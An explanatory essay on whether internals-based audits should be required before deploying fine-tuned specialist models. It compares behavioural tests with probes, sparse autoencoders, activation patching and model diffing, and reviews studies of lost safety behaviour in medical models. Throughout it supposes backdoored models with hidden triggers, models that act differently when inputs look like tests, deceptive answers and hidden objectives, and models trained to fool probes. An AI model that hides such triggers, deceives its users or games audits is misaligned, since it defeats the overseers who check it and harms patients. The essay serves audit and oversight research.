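# Should Internals-Based Audits Be Required Before Deploying Fine-Tuned Specialist Models?

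## What an internals-based audit of a specialist model is

A specialist model is a general AI model (the base model) that has been trained further, or fine-tuned, for one field or task, such as sorting patients' messages by urgency, reviewing contracts or scoring loan applications. Organisations usually approve a specialist by behavioural evaluation, which means judging it by its outputs alone in benchmarks, trials or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad outputs). An internals-based audit is a review before deployment that adds internal evidence to those tests. Internal evidence is any finding from the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) or its activations (the numbers the model computes while processing an input).

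Two models can give the same answers on every test item but arrive at them in different ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on model internals, points out that one may use features that still work in new conditions while the other depends on a shortcut, a cue that happens to predict the right answer in the test data but is not a sound reason for it. Test scores cannot distinguish the two models until the conditions change. Whether regulators should require an examination of a model's internals depends partly on what the available tools can establish, which varies considerably from tool to tool.

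### How a specialist is made

Full fine-tuning continues the base model's training on examples from the new field and lets every weight change. It takes a lot of hardware. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a figure of at least 560 GB of memory for a model with 70 billion weights, against 145 GB for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) describes as the dominant technique for fine-tuning large models. In LoRA the engineer freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a small correction beside it:

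W = W₀ + BA

The adapter is the pair of matrices B and A. If W₀ has d rows and d columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns, where r, the rank, is far smaller than d. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, W₀ holds about 16.8 million numbers, and B and A together hold 131,072.

Adapters are convenient for an auditor because they keep every change from fine-tuning in a separate file, and removing that file restores the base model. After full fine-tuning, the auditor has to obtain the base weights and subtract them to find the changes. The two methods also produce different models. Citing earlier experiments on Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) notes that the weight change from full fine-tuning needs 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter to account for 90% of its variance, and that models with equal accuracy can have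 reached different solutions. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that LoRA models stay closer to what the base model learned. A buyer would therefore learn rather little from an audit of a product's adapter version about a fully fine-tuned version with the same test score.

A customer can also fine-tune a model through a provider's interface without ever holding the weights. In the process described in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the customer uploads a file of at least ten example prompts with the desired answers, names a base model and starts a job. OpenAI updates the weights, and the customer then calls the finished specialist by an ID, like any other OpenAI model. OpenAI tests the result for 13 categories of harmful content and blocks it if too many examples in any category fail. The tests cover only outputs, and none of the categories measures how well the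 model does its specialist task, such as triage, which the guide leaves the customer to evaluate.

This route is narrowing. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027, though fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. The software company Tessl writes that managed fine-tuning is still available from Google, and from Anthropic through Amazon's Bedrock service.

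### Who is involved and what they can reach

An audit of a specialist can involve four parties: the developer of the base model, the fine-tuner, the deployer and the auditor. One organisation may fill several of these roles, but often they are split. For example, a clinic might buy a triage tool from a health-software firm that fine-tuned another company's model. The clinic would then be the party that answers to patients, but it would know the least about the model. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a business that deploys someone else's model usually has the logs, the prompts and the records of what the system did, but not the base model's weights or training data.

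Most discussions of access use software-testing terms that *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adapted to AI.

| Access | What the auditor can reach | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities or some activations | Attacks guided by output probabilities |
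| De facto white-box | Any computation on the model, without the ability to copy its weights | Interpretability tools, fine-tuning by the auditor |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, without restriction | The same, plus copying the model |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data, internal test results | Checks on the data and the development process |

In the table, gradients measure how the output would change if a given internal number changed slightly. Outside-the-box access is independent of the other rows because an auditor may have the training data but no access to the model, or the reverse.

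Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, match these levels to the people who typically have them. A company's own teams have white-box access, trusted outside auditors grey-box, and regulators something between grey and white, while independent researchers and users get black-box access. (What the weights cost to obtain, and from whom, varies with the base model.)

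These terms are less settled than the table suggests. In *AI Forensics*, "grey-box" means access to logs and system prompts but not to the model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts the ability to fine-tune a model as outside-the-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. A contract or statute that promised "grey-box access" without defining it would therefore promise very little. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) also distinguish access to the model from information about it and from time to work, and time can be the most limited of the three. They note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Auditors of a specialist model should also request the same access to its base model, since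 some of the most useful questions are about what fine-tuning changed.

### What the model does

Evidence about a model comes at three levels: what the model does, what its activations encode, and what it causally uses to produce an output. Barez and colleagues describe a similar progression from behavioural tests, to methods that locate information, to methods that show how a computation produces behaviour. The clinic, model and figures in the example below are invented to illustrate the differences.

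Suppose a clinic tests a triage model on 200 patient messages, of which nurses have labeled 40 urgent and 160 routine. The model flags 36 of the urgent messages and 16 of the routine ones. Its sensitivity, the share of urgent messages it flags, is 36/40, or 90%. Its false-positive rate, the share of routine messages it flags, is 16/160, or 10%. People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong, which here is 16/52, or 31%.

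Unlike both of these rates, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on where the clinic sets the threshold for a flag. It is the chance that a randomly chosen urgent message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen routine one. For example, three urgent messages might score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four routine messages 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The urgent message scores higher in eleven of the twelve urgent–routine pairs, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

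The same 200 messages also differ in length. Of the urgent messages, 36 are long and 4 are short; of the routine ones, 20 are long and 140 are short. The model flagged 52 messages, all of them long. The only urgent messages it missed were the four short ones, including one that reads "crushing chest pain, left arm numb".

That pattern would fit a model that relies on message length, but with only four cases it could also be chance. A tester who suspects length can check without examining the model's internals, by padding short urgent messages with polite filler and seeing whether the model then flags them. If it does, the tester has shown that length affects the decision. Behavioural evaluation can therefore catch this fault, but only if somebody thinks to test length, and nothing in the clinic's headline figures of 90% and 10% would suggest doing so.

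### What the activations encode

A linear probe is a simple classifier that an auditor trains to read a chosen property from a model's activations. The auditor runs a few thousand messages through the triage model and records the activations at one layer, that is, at one of the successive stages of its computation. Each record is a long list of numbers, h. The auditor labels each message with the property in question, here "long" or "short", and fits the weights w and the constant b in

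ŷ = g(w·h + b)

where w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and g turns the sum into a probability. The output is a prediction for each new message, and the auditor scores the predictions against the true labels. Say the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.97 on messages it has not seen.

The auditor may then claim that length is decodable from that layer. Barez and colleagues stress that this does not show the model uses the information, which may be left over from earlier processing and play no part in later steps. This is a particular concern in the triage case, because length is such a basic property of a text that a probe could probably find it in almost any language model, including one that triages perfectly. A standard precaution is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels. If the real probe is right 94% of the time and the random-label probe 52%,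 the 42-point gap suggests that the activations carry the property and that the probe has not merely memorised its examples, but it does not show that the model uses the property.

Decodability is enough for some purposes. A hospital that wants an alarm for a certain internal state cares much more about whether the alarm works than why. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, cite probes that distinguished honest answers from strategically deceptive ones with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. The probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that they wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones. These two rates are more useful to a deployer than the AUROC because they describe how the alarm would perform at a particular setting.

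With a probe, the auditor must already have thought of length. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that takes in activations from a large body of text and learns to rebuild each one from a few entries in a big dictionary:

h ≈ Dz, with most entries of z equal to zero

Each column of D is a direction in activation space, called a feature, and z records how strongly each feature is active. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activations and the total activity in z, so that only a few features are active at once. A person, or often another AI model, then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a name for it.

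Applying this to the triage model might yield thousands of features, including one that is active on complaints about the chest and breathing and another that is active on long, rambling messages. If the rambling-message feature is active on 50 of the 52 flagged messages and the chest feature on 14, the auditor has a lead that nobody had to think of beforehand, but the counts don't establish why the model flagged those messages. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) says that an SAE gives evidence of a sparse set of directions that rebuilds the activations well, and that people tend to read it as the set of concepts the model has, which is a much stronger claim. According to Barez and colleagues, a probe is often better at detecting something the auditor already knows to look for and has labelled examples of.

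### What the model causally uses

Causal evidence comes from changing part of the model and measuring what happens to its behaviour. In activation patching the auditor takes two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the chest-pain message above and the same message padded to 120 words. The auditor runs the short version and saves its activations. Then the auditor runs the padded version and, partway through, overwrites the activations of one component S with the saved ones, letting the rest of the computation go on as normal. The effect is

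effect of S on x = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S replaced))

Here x is the padded message, f is the model, and M is a single number computed from its output, such as the score for "urgent" minus the score for "routine". Suppose M is 2.0 for the padded message, which the model flags, and −0.5 after the auditor patches one component in a middle layer. The effect is 2.5, and the model no longer flags the message. If patching any other component moves M by less than 0.2, the auditor can say that most of the padding's effect on the decision for this message passes through this component. The padding test had already shown that length matters, but patching shows where in the model it matters, which an engineer would need to know to repair or monitor the problem.

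Ablation uses the same formula, with the replacement set to zero or to the component's average activation. An auditor can also remove only the direction w that the probe found and leave the rest of the activation alone:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

In this hypothetical case, removing the length direction on all 200 messages reduces the flags on routine messages from 16 to 5 and on urgent messages from 36 to 22. Removing a random direction instead changes two flags in total. The model evidently relied on length for many of its right answers as well as its wrong ones, so the 90% sensitivity that the clinic approved depended partly on a quirk of the test data.

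If nothing had changed, the auditor could not have concluded that the model ignores length. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may store the same information in several places, so that removing one copy leaves the behaviour intact. Internal tools are therefore better at showing that a model uses something than at supporting absence claims (claims that a model lacks some property).

Steering adds a direction to the activations, whereas ablation removes one. The auditor computes the average activation on long messages, subtracts the average on short ones, and adds a multiple of the difference, v, to the activations on each new input: h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. If this switches 60 of the 140 short routine messages from routine to urgent, and a random vector of the same size switches 3, then the direction can change the model's decision. It is less certain that the direction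 ordinarily does so, because strong steering may work through pathways the model does not normally use. Steering results seem to me too persuasive on this point, and ablation on unaltered messages is a better guide to how the model ordinarily works.

An informative probe does not guarantee an effective intervention. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models that handle both images and text. In Chameleon-7B, the probe was informative and intervening along a single direction worked. In the part of BAGEL that interprets inputs, the probe was also informative, but intervening along a single direction or a 16-dimensional set of directions had no selective effect, apparently because the information was entangled with the model's general abilities. The paper also notes that sweeping a model with probes takes little compute, while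 sweeping it with interventions takes a lot, which tempts auditors to stop once they have found what the activations encode.

Even a successful intervention supports a narrower claim than people often draw from it. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a model refusing harmful requests. If a change at some layer alters refusal, we can conclude that it does so under the tested conditions, but not that the layer is *the* mechanism of refusal or that the result will hold for new kinds of attack. Joshi and colleagues also distinguish questions about a single case, such as whether a different activation would have changed the outcome for a particular prompt. A patient whose message went unflagged would be asking this kind of question, which can't be answered from an average over 200 other messages.

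### What fine-tuning changed

Model diffing compares the weights or activations of the specialist with those of its base model. The auditor runs the same messages through both and looks for features that are new, stronger, weaker or used differently. One method trains an SAE on the differences between the two models' activations. Another uses a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns one dictionary of features for both models.

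In the triage example, the rambling-message feature might be equally active in both models even if fine-tuning changed how the specialist uses it. To check, the auditor could ask the base model to sort the same messages and repeat the patching experiment on it. Suppose the effect is 0.1 in the base model, compared with 2.5 in the specialist. Both models then encode length, but only the specialist acts on it, so fine-tuning introduced the reliance. Outside-the-box access would have led to the likely cause faster, because the auditor could have counted the words in the fine-tuning file's urgent and routine examples in a few minutes.

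Diffs built on learned dictionaries are known to list features as new when fine-tuning has only rotated them slightly, and Barez and colleagues advise treating each such feature as a hypothesis until an intervention confirms it. They also describe a version that needs no access to the weights, in which a language model reads many pairs of responses from the two models and summarises how they differ. In one benchmark, it matched an SAE-based comparison on many dimensions and picked up more abstract differences in behaviour. Because this version uses only the models' responses, it is a form of behavioural evaluation, and a customer who fine-tuned through a provider's interface could still carry it out.

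## The arguments for and against requiring internal evidence

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that behavioural evaluation has some value and that inspecting a model's internals could not justify deployment by itself. They disagree about whether output tests can support a smaller set of claims, and whether today's internal tools can support those claims any better.

### What output tests leave open

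Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only query a model cannot test every possible input, so they choose the ones they think relevant and can miss problems they didn't anticipate. Such tests, they add, are unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (behaviours that appear only when an input contains a certain trigger). A developer who knows the tests in advance can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. When a test does expose a failure, it reveals little about the cause, so the usual remedy is more training on similar examples, which may not fix it.

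An auditor who has the weights can search for failures instead of sampling for them. Gradients show which changes to an input would push the model towards a bad output, so the auditor can follow them step by step. The auditor can also change the activations directly by small amounts, which is impossible with text because it comes in whole words. Casper and colleagues note that researchers computed some of the most effective attacks against GPT-4 and Claude 2 using an open-weight model, then tried them on the closed ones. Anyone could attack a specialist the same way if its base model is public, so an auditor who could only send queries would have less to work with than the attackers.

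All this supports giving auditors access to the weights, but it does not yet support requiring them to report internal evidence. An auditor could use the weights only to find better attacks, then report how the model behaved under those attacks. Casper and colleagues themselves call white-box and outside-the-box access necessary but not sufficient for a rigorous audit.

### The audit gap and fragile assurance

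Seth and Sankarapu approach internal evidence through the law. Governments increasingly ask for evidence that an advanced model has no hidden objectives or will not escape human control. Seth and Sankarapu define the "audit gap" as the difference between the access this evidence requires and the access independent verifiers can get in practice. They coded 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks for this gap. Under California's SB-53, for example, developers of frontier models report on catastrophic risks in their own words, and they can comply fully even if no outsider can check their claims. Singapore's AI Verify toolkit did best, largely because it focuses on what an outside tester can reproduce, such as bias metrics and robustness to specified inputs.

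The paper's second term, fragile assurance, means a safety claim that an independent party cannot reproducibly check or that goes further than its evidence supports. A fragile claim may well be true. A vendor's report that its triage model flagged 36 of 40 urgent messages is sound if a buyer can rerun the test, but it would be fragile to claim from the same test that the model has no hidden failure modes.

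The coding of the 21 instruments has limitations. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of them against the primary legal text, and they acknowledge that deciding what access a verifier ought to have is partly a value judgement. They also coded the duties of model providers, which usually differ from those of deployers, and they say the scheme does not work for open-weight models. Many specialists are open-weight models fine-tuned by companies other than the original provider, so it is unclear how large the audit gap is for specialists.

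Seth and Sankarapu's division of claims by type is more useful here. The first three columns below follow their paper, and the last adds invented examples for a triage model.

| Claim | Behavioural tests | Internal evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias or robustness | Sufficient | Not needed | Sensitivity differs by under 5 points between age groups |
| Presence of a capability | Sufficient | Not needed | The model flags at least 90% of urgent messages |
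| Absence of a hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed | No trigger makes the model favour one insurer's patients |
| Absence of deception | Insufficient | Needed | The model never gives nurses false reasons in order to get a rating accepted |

Most of what a clinic wants to know before it buys a triage model falls in the top two rows. Seth and Sankarapu therefore don't support requiring internal evidence of a specialist's accuracy or fairness. Even for absence claims, they recommend voluntary pilots rather than a mandate because they consider the tools immature. In an earlier paper, *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) took a stronger position. They called internal transparency "not optional but a basic requirement" for aligned systems and listed regulatory mandates as one way to achieve it.

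Casper and colleagues would put bias in a different row. They point out that a system can pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its reasoning. Both positions can hold, depending on how the claim about bias is worded. A tester can measure whether "approval rates for these two groups differ by less than two points among applicants like these". But "the model makes no use of ethnicity, directly or through a proxy such as postcode" is an absence claim, as is "the triage model relies on no shortcut". A regulator who wants to rely on behavioural tests can often do so by asking for the measurable version, but will learn less from it.

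### Why a clean record does not establish absence

Imagine two triage models that give identical answers to every message in a test. One has no backdoor, but the other rates as routine any message containing a particular string of characters, which someone slipped into the fine-tuning data. No test message contains the string, so an auditor could not tell from the results which model is on sale. The difference matters to patients only because the clinic will receive messages that the test did not cover.

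How much does a clean record establish? If a model fails on a proportion p of inputs, the chance that it gets through n independent tests without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 tests and sees no failures. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set the expression equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If a model passes about 3,000 tests without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1% (roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). For a service that handles 2,000 messages a day, that still allows up to about two failures a day on average.

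The bound also depends on what the auditor counts as a test. If the 3,000 prompts are 100 prompts in 30 wordings each, and the wordings of a prompt tend to succeed or fail together, the auditor has something closer to 100 tests and a bound of 3%. The clinic in the earlier example had only 40 urgent messages, so even a perfect score on those would have left a miss rate of 7% plausible. Lowering that to 0.1% would require 3,000 urgent messages, or about 15,000 messages in all if one in five is urgent.

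More important, the bound applies only to inputs like those tested. Take a trigger that turns up once in a million prompts. The chance that 3,000 prompts include it is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3000 ≈ 0.003

or about 0.3%. An auditor who wanted a 95% chance of meeting it would need some three million prompts. In normal use the clinic would also meet it rarely, about once every 500 days at 2,000 messages a day, and if the trigger arose by accident that may be tolerable. An attacker who knows the trigger can use it every time, however, and then its frequency in ordinary messages is beside the point.

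The same arithmetic shows how much a clean record should change an auditor's opinion. Suppose the auditor initially puts the chance of a serious hidden flaw at 2%. If the flaw would appear in one prompt in a thousand, 3,000 clean tests lower that estimate to 0.1%. If it would appear in one in a million, they lower it only to 1.99%. If the model behaves differently whenever an input looks like a test, a clean record is equally likely with or without the flaw, so the estimate stays at 2% however many tests are run.

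These figures assume that the auditor samples at random, so they understate what behavioural evaluation can find, since a good red team looks for failures deliberately. Internal evidence can have the same limitation. If the backdoor affects the activations only when the string is present, testing 3,000 messages without the string will not reveal it in either the activations or the outputs. Internal evidence helps show that a flaw is absent when the flaw would leave a trace in the weights or in the activations on ordinary inputs, or when gradients help the auditor find the trigger faster than guessing would.

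Casper and colleagues give an example of an internal test for absence, in which an auditor worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the activations whether a user has said they are conservative or liberal, the model has nothing to base the pandering on. That result would be stronger evidence against pandering than any set of inoffensive transcripts. The reasoning is sound, but the test will seldom give that result, because a capable language model probably encodes almost anything a user states outright. Once the classifier succeeds, the auditor still has to find out whether the model uses the information. The test is more likely to show absence for properties that the input never mentions, such as a loan applicant's religion.

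### Approving uses instead of models

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case against a requirement in *The Open-Box Fallacy*. They accept that internal evidence is relevant to deployment, which they call the open-box principle, but argue that it is a fallacy to make it the decisive condition. In their view, internal evidence is unnecessary where somebody can check the outputs independently, and insufficient where a deployment has no monitoring, nobody accountable for it and no way for the people affected to appeal. A parole office, for example, could do serious harm by using a fully understood model without these safeguards.

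They also argue that permission should be tied to a specific use, because a model's ability can differ sharply between similar tasks. They cite a field experiment in which consultants using AI did better on many tasks but were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer on a managerial problem just beyond what the AI could do. The same base model might be acceptable for drafting letters and unacceptable for unsupervised diagnosis, and whoever builds it into the workflow should be responsible for verifying that use.

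Approving each use separately suits specialist models, since each comes with an intended use. But it leaves questions about the model itself. If ten clinics install the same triage model, each deployment needs its own approval, but all ten share the same weights, so a backdoor in those weights is present in all of them. Having each clinic look for it separately would be wasteful, and most clinics could not do it.

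Konrad and colleagues make a good practical point about where regulators are weakest. They cite a 2024 review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found a prospective study for surveillance after release in the documents of only 62 (9.0%). A regulator who can add only one new requirement might well do more good by requiring monitoring. But monitoring finds failures after they have reached patients, and only if someone recognises that the model caused them. When a clinic overlooks an urgent message and the patient calls an ambulance, nobody may think to check the triage software.

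#### The comparison with surgeons

Societies have always relied on experts whose thinking nobody can inspect. Konrad and colleagues observe that a licensing board can license a surgeon on evidence of competence in a defined role, without a theory of the surgeon's cognition. Licensing works alongside supervised practice, monitoring of outcomes, malpractice liability and a procedure for withdrawing the licence. They say that requiring an explanation of an AI model's internal mechanism applies a different standard to a different question, rather than a stricter version of normal practice.

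The comparison is persuasive about institutions but less so about the evidence they need, because a board examining a surgeon already knows a great deal about people. It can assume that an odd string of characters on a form won't make a competent surgeon operate disastrously. Nobody has comparable knowledge about a model that a firm fine-tuned last month. A model's bad habits are also present in every copy, rather than confined to one individual as a surgeon's are. Boards don't examine surgeons' neurons, but doing so would currently tell them nothing useful, so their practice reveals little about what they would want if it could.

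In other respects, models are easier to examine than surgeons. Testers can give a model the same examination ten thousand times in an afternoon, changing one detail each time, which would be impossible with a surgeon. Behavioural evidence about a model can therefore be far richer than anything a licensing board sees, which is a reason to collect more of it than a test of 200 messages provides.

Konrad and colleagues concede that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct signal of deceptive objectives, and that internal evidence is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. But they reject its use as a universal gate. Seth and Sankarapu don't propose a universal gate either, so the two papers are closer on this point than their titles suggest. The two groups still disagree about how often specialist models raise questions that only internal evidence could answer.

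### Black-box access as the minimum

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an auditor needs, at minimum, to be able to query the finished model. Training data and training procedures are poor substitutes, because the same data and procedure can produce models that behave quite differently. Cen and Alur compare querying a model to crash-testing a car, and having access to its weights to inspecting every component as well.

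Query access also has practical advantages. It exposes few trade secrets, costs relatively little and can be used before release. Because it does not depend on a model's internal workings, an auditor can run the same test on competing products and repeat it after every update. Repeat testing is especially important for specialist models, since a vendor may retrain a contract-review model every few weeks. The same set of contracts can be used to test each version, whereas a probe trained on one version's activations may need retraining for the next.

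Cen and Alur go too far when they write that the results of black-box audits "are guaranteed to be faithful" to a system's behaviour in practice. That is true of the same input under the same conditions, but the absence problem arises from inputs the auditor never tried. They do acknowledge that black-box audits have blind spots, including the developer's intentions and working practices, and that auditors will often need further information. They argue for query access as a minimum, so citing their paper against internal audits in general goes beyond what they argue.

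Their more original suggestion is to treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the null hypothesis (what the auditor assumes until the evidence overturns it) serves as a legal presumption. If the presumption is that the model complies, 3,000 clean tests do not overturn it, and the model goes on sale. Suppose instead that the law presumes the model has a one-in-a-million trigger and requires the developer to rebut this. A model with such a trigger would pass all 3,000 tests 99.7% of the time, so the clean record is far too weak to rebut the presumption. The same evidence leads to opposite decisions depending on who bears the burden of proof, and who should bear it is a political question. A presumption of compliance seems reasonable for a tool that suggests contract clauses to a lawyer, but it is harder to defend for a tool that decides, with no human review, who gets an ambulance.

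Behavioural tests can also improve. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, want evaluators to vary a system's surroundings and study its pattern of actions instead of relying on a success rate. They cite a comparison of walking robots in which a very simple controller that just repeats a rhythm was competitive with learned controllers on the usual benchmarks. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers deteriorated sharply while the simple one kept working. So a tester can sometimes expose a difference in how two systems work without examining the internals of either. But Cherep and colleagues also warn, drawing on animal research, that failure to detect a capacity does not establish its absence, so better behavioural tests do not resolve the argument about absence claims.

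### Whether internal tools can do better

The case for requiring internal evidence depends on showing both that tests cannot prove that a problem is absent and that internal tools can do better. Some of the people who build those tools doubt the second claim. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a neural network. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda now thinks that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking.

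This pessimism has several grounds. Features can be spread across many neurons, and the tools that separate them, such as SAEs, make errors and miss some features. Researchers have no known correct explanation to check theirs against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of half-learned rules and special cases alongside some tidy mechanisms. Above all, proving that something is absent is as hard with internal tests as with behavioural ones. An auditor who has explained 99% of a model has not shown that the remaining 1% is harmless, and nobody knows what percentage would be enough. It is inconsistent to reject behavioural tests because they cannot prove that a model is free of deception but accept internal tests that cannot prove it either.

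That inconsistency rules out any claim that internal evidence gives certainty, but it only weakens the claim that internal evidence helps. Suppose that behavioural tests miss 10% of flawed models and a probe misses half of them. If the two fail independently, only 5% of flawed models pass both, so even a mediocre probe halves the number missed. Or suppose that an internal check flags 80% of models with a hidden objective and 10% of those without one. An auditor who initially put the chance of a hidden objective at 2% would lower it to about 0.5% after a clean result and raise it to about 14% after a flag. Both changes are useful, but about six in seven flags would be false, so a rule that barred every flagged model from sale would mostly bar sound ones. These rates are invented. Real ones would have to come from trials on models whose flaws are known, and without them auditors cannot tell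 how much weight to give a clean internal result.

Philosophers have raised a different difficulty: it is hard to tell what an internal state represents. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) considers probes that seem to find a model's "beliefs". A person may believe something, or merely accept it and act on it for now. We distinguish the two by changing the stakes or the evidence and watching what the person does. A probe that learns to separate true statements from false ones cannot make this distinction. It may not even be detecting truth, since "widely believed by experts" would describe nearly the same statements. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers must first study behaviour across many contexts. They expect internal tools to contribute, but not to provide the largest part of the explanation.

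In the triage model, a probe for "urgent" might actually detect "what this clinic's nurses tend to mark as urgent". The two differ only on messages that the nurses habitually get wrong, so the auditor has to collect such messages to tell which one the probe detects. This problem is small for a simple shortcut like message length, because anyone can count words and an ablation can show whether the model depends on length. It is much greater for deception and hidden objectives, where the auditor wants to attribute something like an intention to the model. Internal evidence is therefore hardest to interpret for the same claims that Seth and Sankarapu think require it.

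Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their own proposal is that regulators might replace one fragile assurance with another that looks more scientific. Sengupta and colleagues had already warned of "explanation theater", meaning convincing accounts of how a model works that fail under scrutiny and give auditors false confidence. A developer could also train a model to satisfy a known probe. Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose relying on agreement between a probe, a patching experiment and a comparison with the model before training, since three methods are harder to fool than one. If pilots cannot make such evidence reproducible, they say governments should narrow the safety claims they ask for. They also say some results would count against their proposal, such as evaluators routinely catching hidden objectives without internal evidence, or internal comparisons proving no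 better than well-designed behavioural tests.

### What changes when the model is narrow

Nearly all of these arguments concern large general models. When critics point out that tests and safety cases are enough in aviation and medicine, Seth and Sankarapu reply that physics or chemistry limits how aircraft and medical devices operate, and that frontier AI has no such limits. A fine-tuned specialist model may have some limits of this kind. Cherep and colleagues distinguish static systems such as credit-risk models, which turn one input into one output for a person to act on, from agents that make long sequences of decisions in changing environments.

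Whether a specialist model can be tested exhaustively depends more on the kind of input it accepts than on its field. If a lender's model accepts only a form with ten questions and five possible answers to each, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, ways to fill it in, and an auditor could run them all. The auditor would still have to judge which decisions were wrong, but a claim that the model has no hidden trigger would rest on a complete check. If the form also had a box for a 50-word comment, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there would be 10²⁰⁰ possible comments alone. The model would still specialize in credit, but exhaustive testing would be impossible. Removing the comment box may therefore give a deployer more assurance than commissioning a probe.

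Restricting the output also helps, though less completely. A triage model that can return only "urgent", "soon" or "routine" cannot leak records or talk a nurse into anything, but it can still return the wrong label when a trigger appears.

Most specialist models made from language models accept free text and retain much of what the base model learned. A LoRA adapter for triage changes the model's behaviour, but it leaves in place billions of weights that the base model's developer trained on data the clinic has never seen. Tests that use patients' messages reveal little about how the model responds to other kinds of text, which it will receive as soon as a patient pastes in a web page or an attacker types into the form.

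Auditing the base model once and letting every specialist rely on the result would save a lot of duplicated work, but fine-tuning can invalidate the findings. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed a language model's safety measures. A finding that something is absent from the base model therefore does not carry over to the specialist unless someone checks that it still holds after fine-tuning.

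## Failures found in released specialist models

The experiments above show that fine-tuning on harmful examples can make a model less safe, but few firms train a medical or legal model on such data. Studies of released specialist models give more mixed results. Developers often don't say how they trained these models, so some of the evidence below comes from models that researchers fine-tuned themselves with ordinary methods.

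### Loss of safety behaviour

Developers train general chat models to refuse harmful requests. A firm that fine-tunes one on medical text usually does not want to change this behavior, and its tests of medical accuracy would not reveal a change.

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,345 Japanese conversations based on 67 ethical guidelines from the Japan Medical Association. In a typical conversation, the user starts with a harmless academic question, moves to a fictional framing and makes an openly harmful request on the third turn. Two other language models scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest), and their scores correlated well (0.80) with those of human annotators on a sample of 327 replies. The test included the base models for two of the medical models, and both medical models scored as less safe than their base models. Alibaba's open-weight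 Qwen3-8B scored 5.60, while II-Medical-8B, which is built on it, scored 4.50. Qwen3-32B scored 6.40, and II-Medical-32B-Preview scored 4.85.

This test was purely behavioural. The median score across all models fell from 9.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the third, but the requests also became worse over those turns, so the drop does not show that a tester needs long conversations to find the loss.

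A larger comparison, by contrast, found no significant difference in safety between medical models and their general counterparts. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 models control of a simulated robot in a patient's room and issued 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. A judge model decided whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles. Of 14 medical models, seven committed fewer violations than their general counterparts and seven did not. On average, the medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower (p = 0.451). The UltraMedical models were safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. MedGemma was less safe in its 4-billion-weight version and safer in its 27-billion-weight version.

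The two results are compatible. If each pair were equally likely to come out better or worse, both of Liu and colleagues' pairs would come out worse a quarter of the time. Both medical models also have the same developer and base family, so they are closer to one observation than two. Nakao and Takemoto's average is near zero because changes in opposite directions cancel out, so it does not show that medical fine-tuning is harmless. A hospital buying one model can infer very little about that model from the average.

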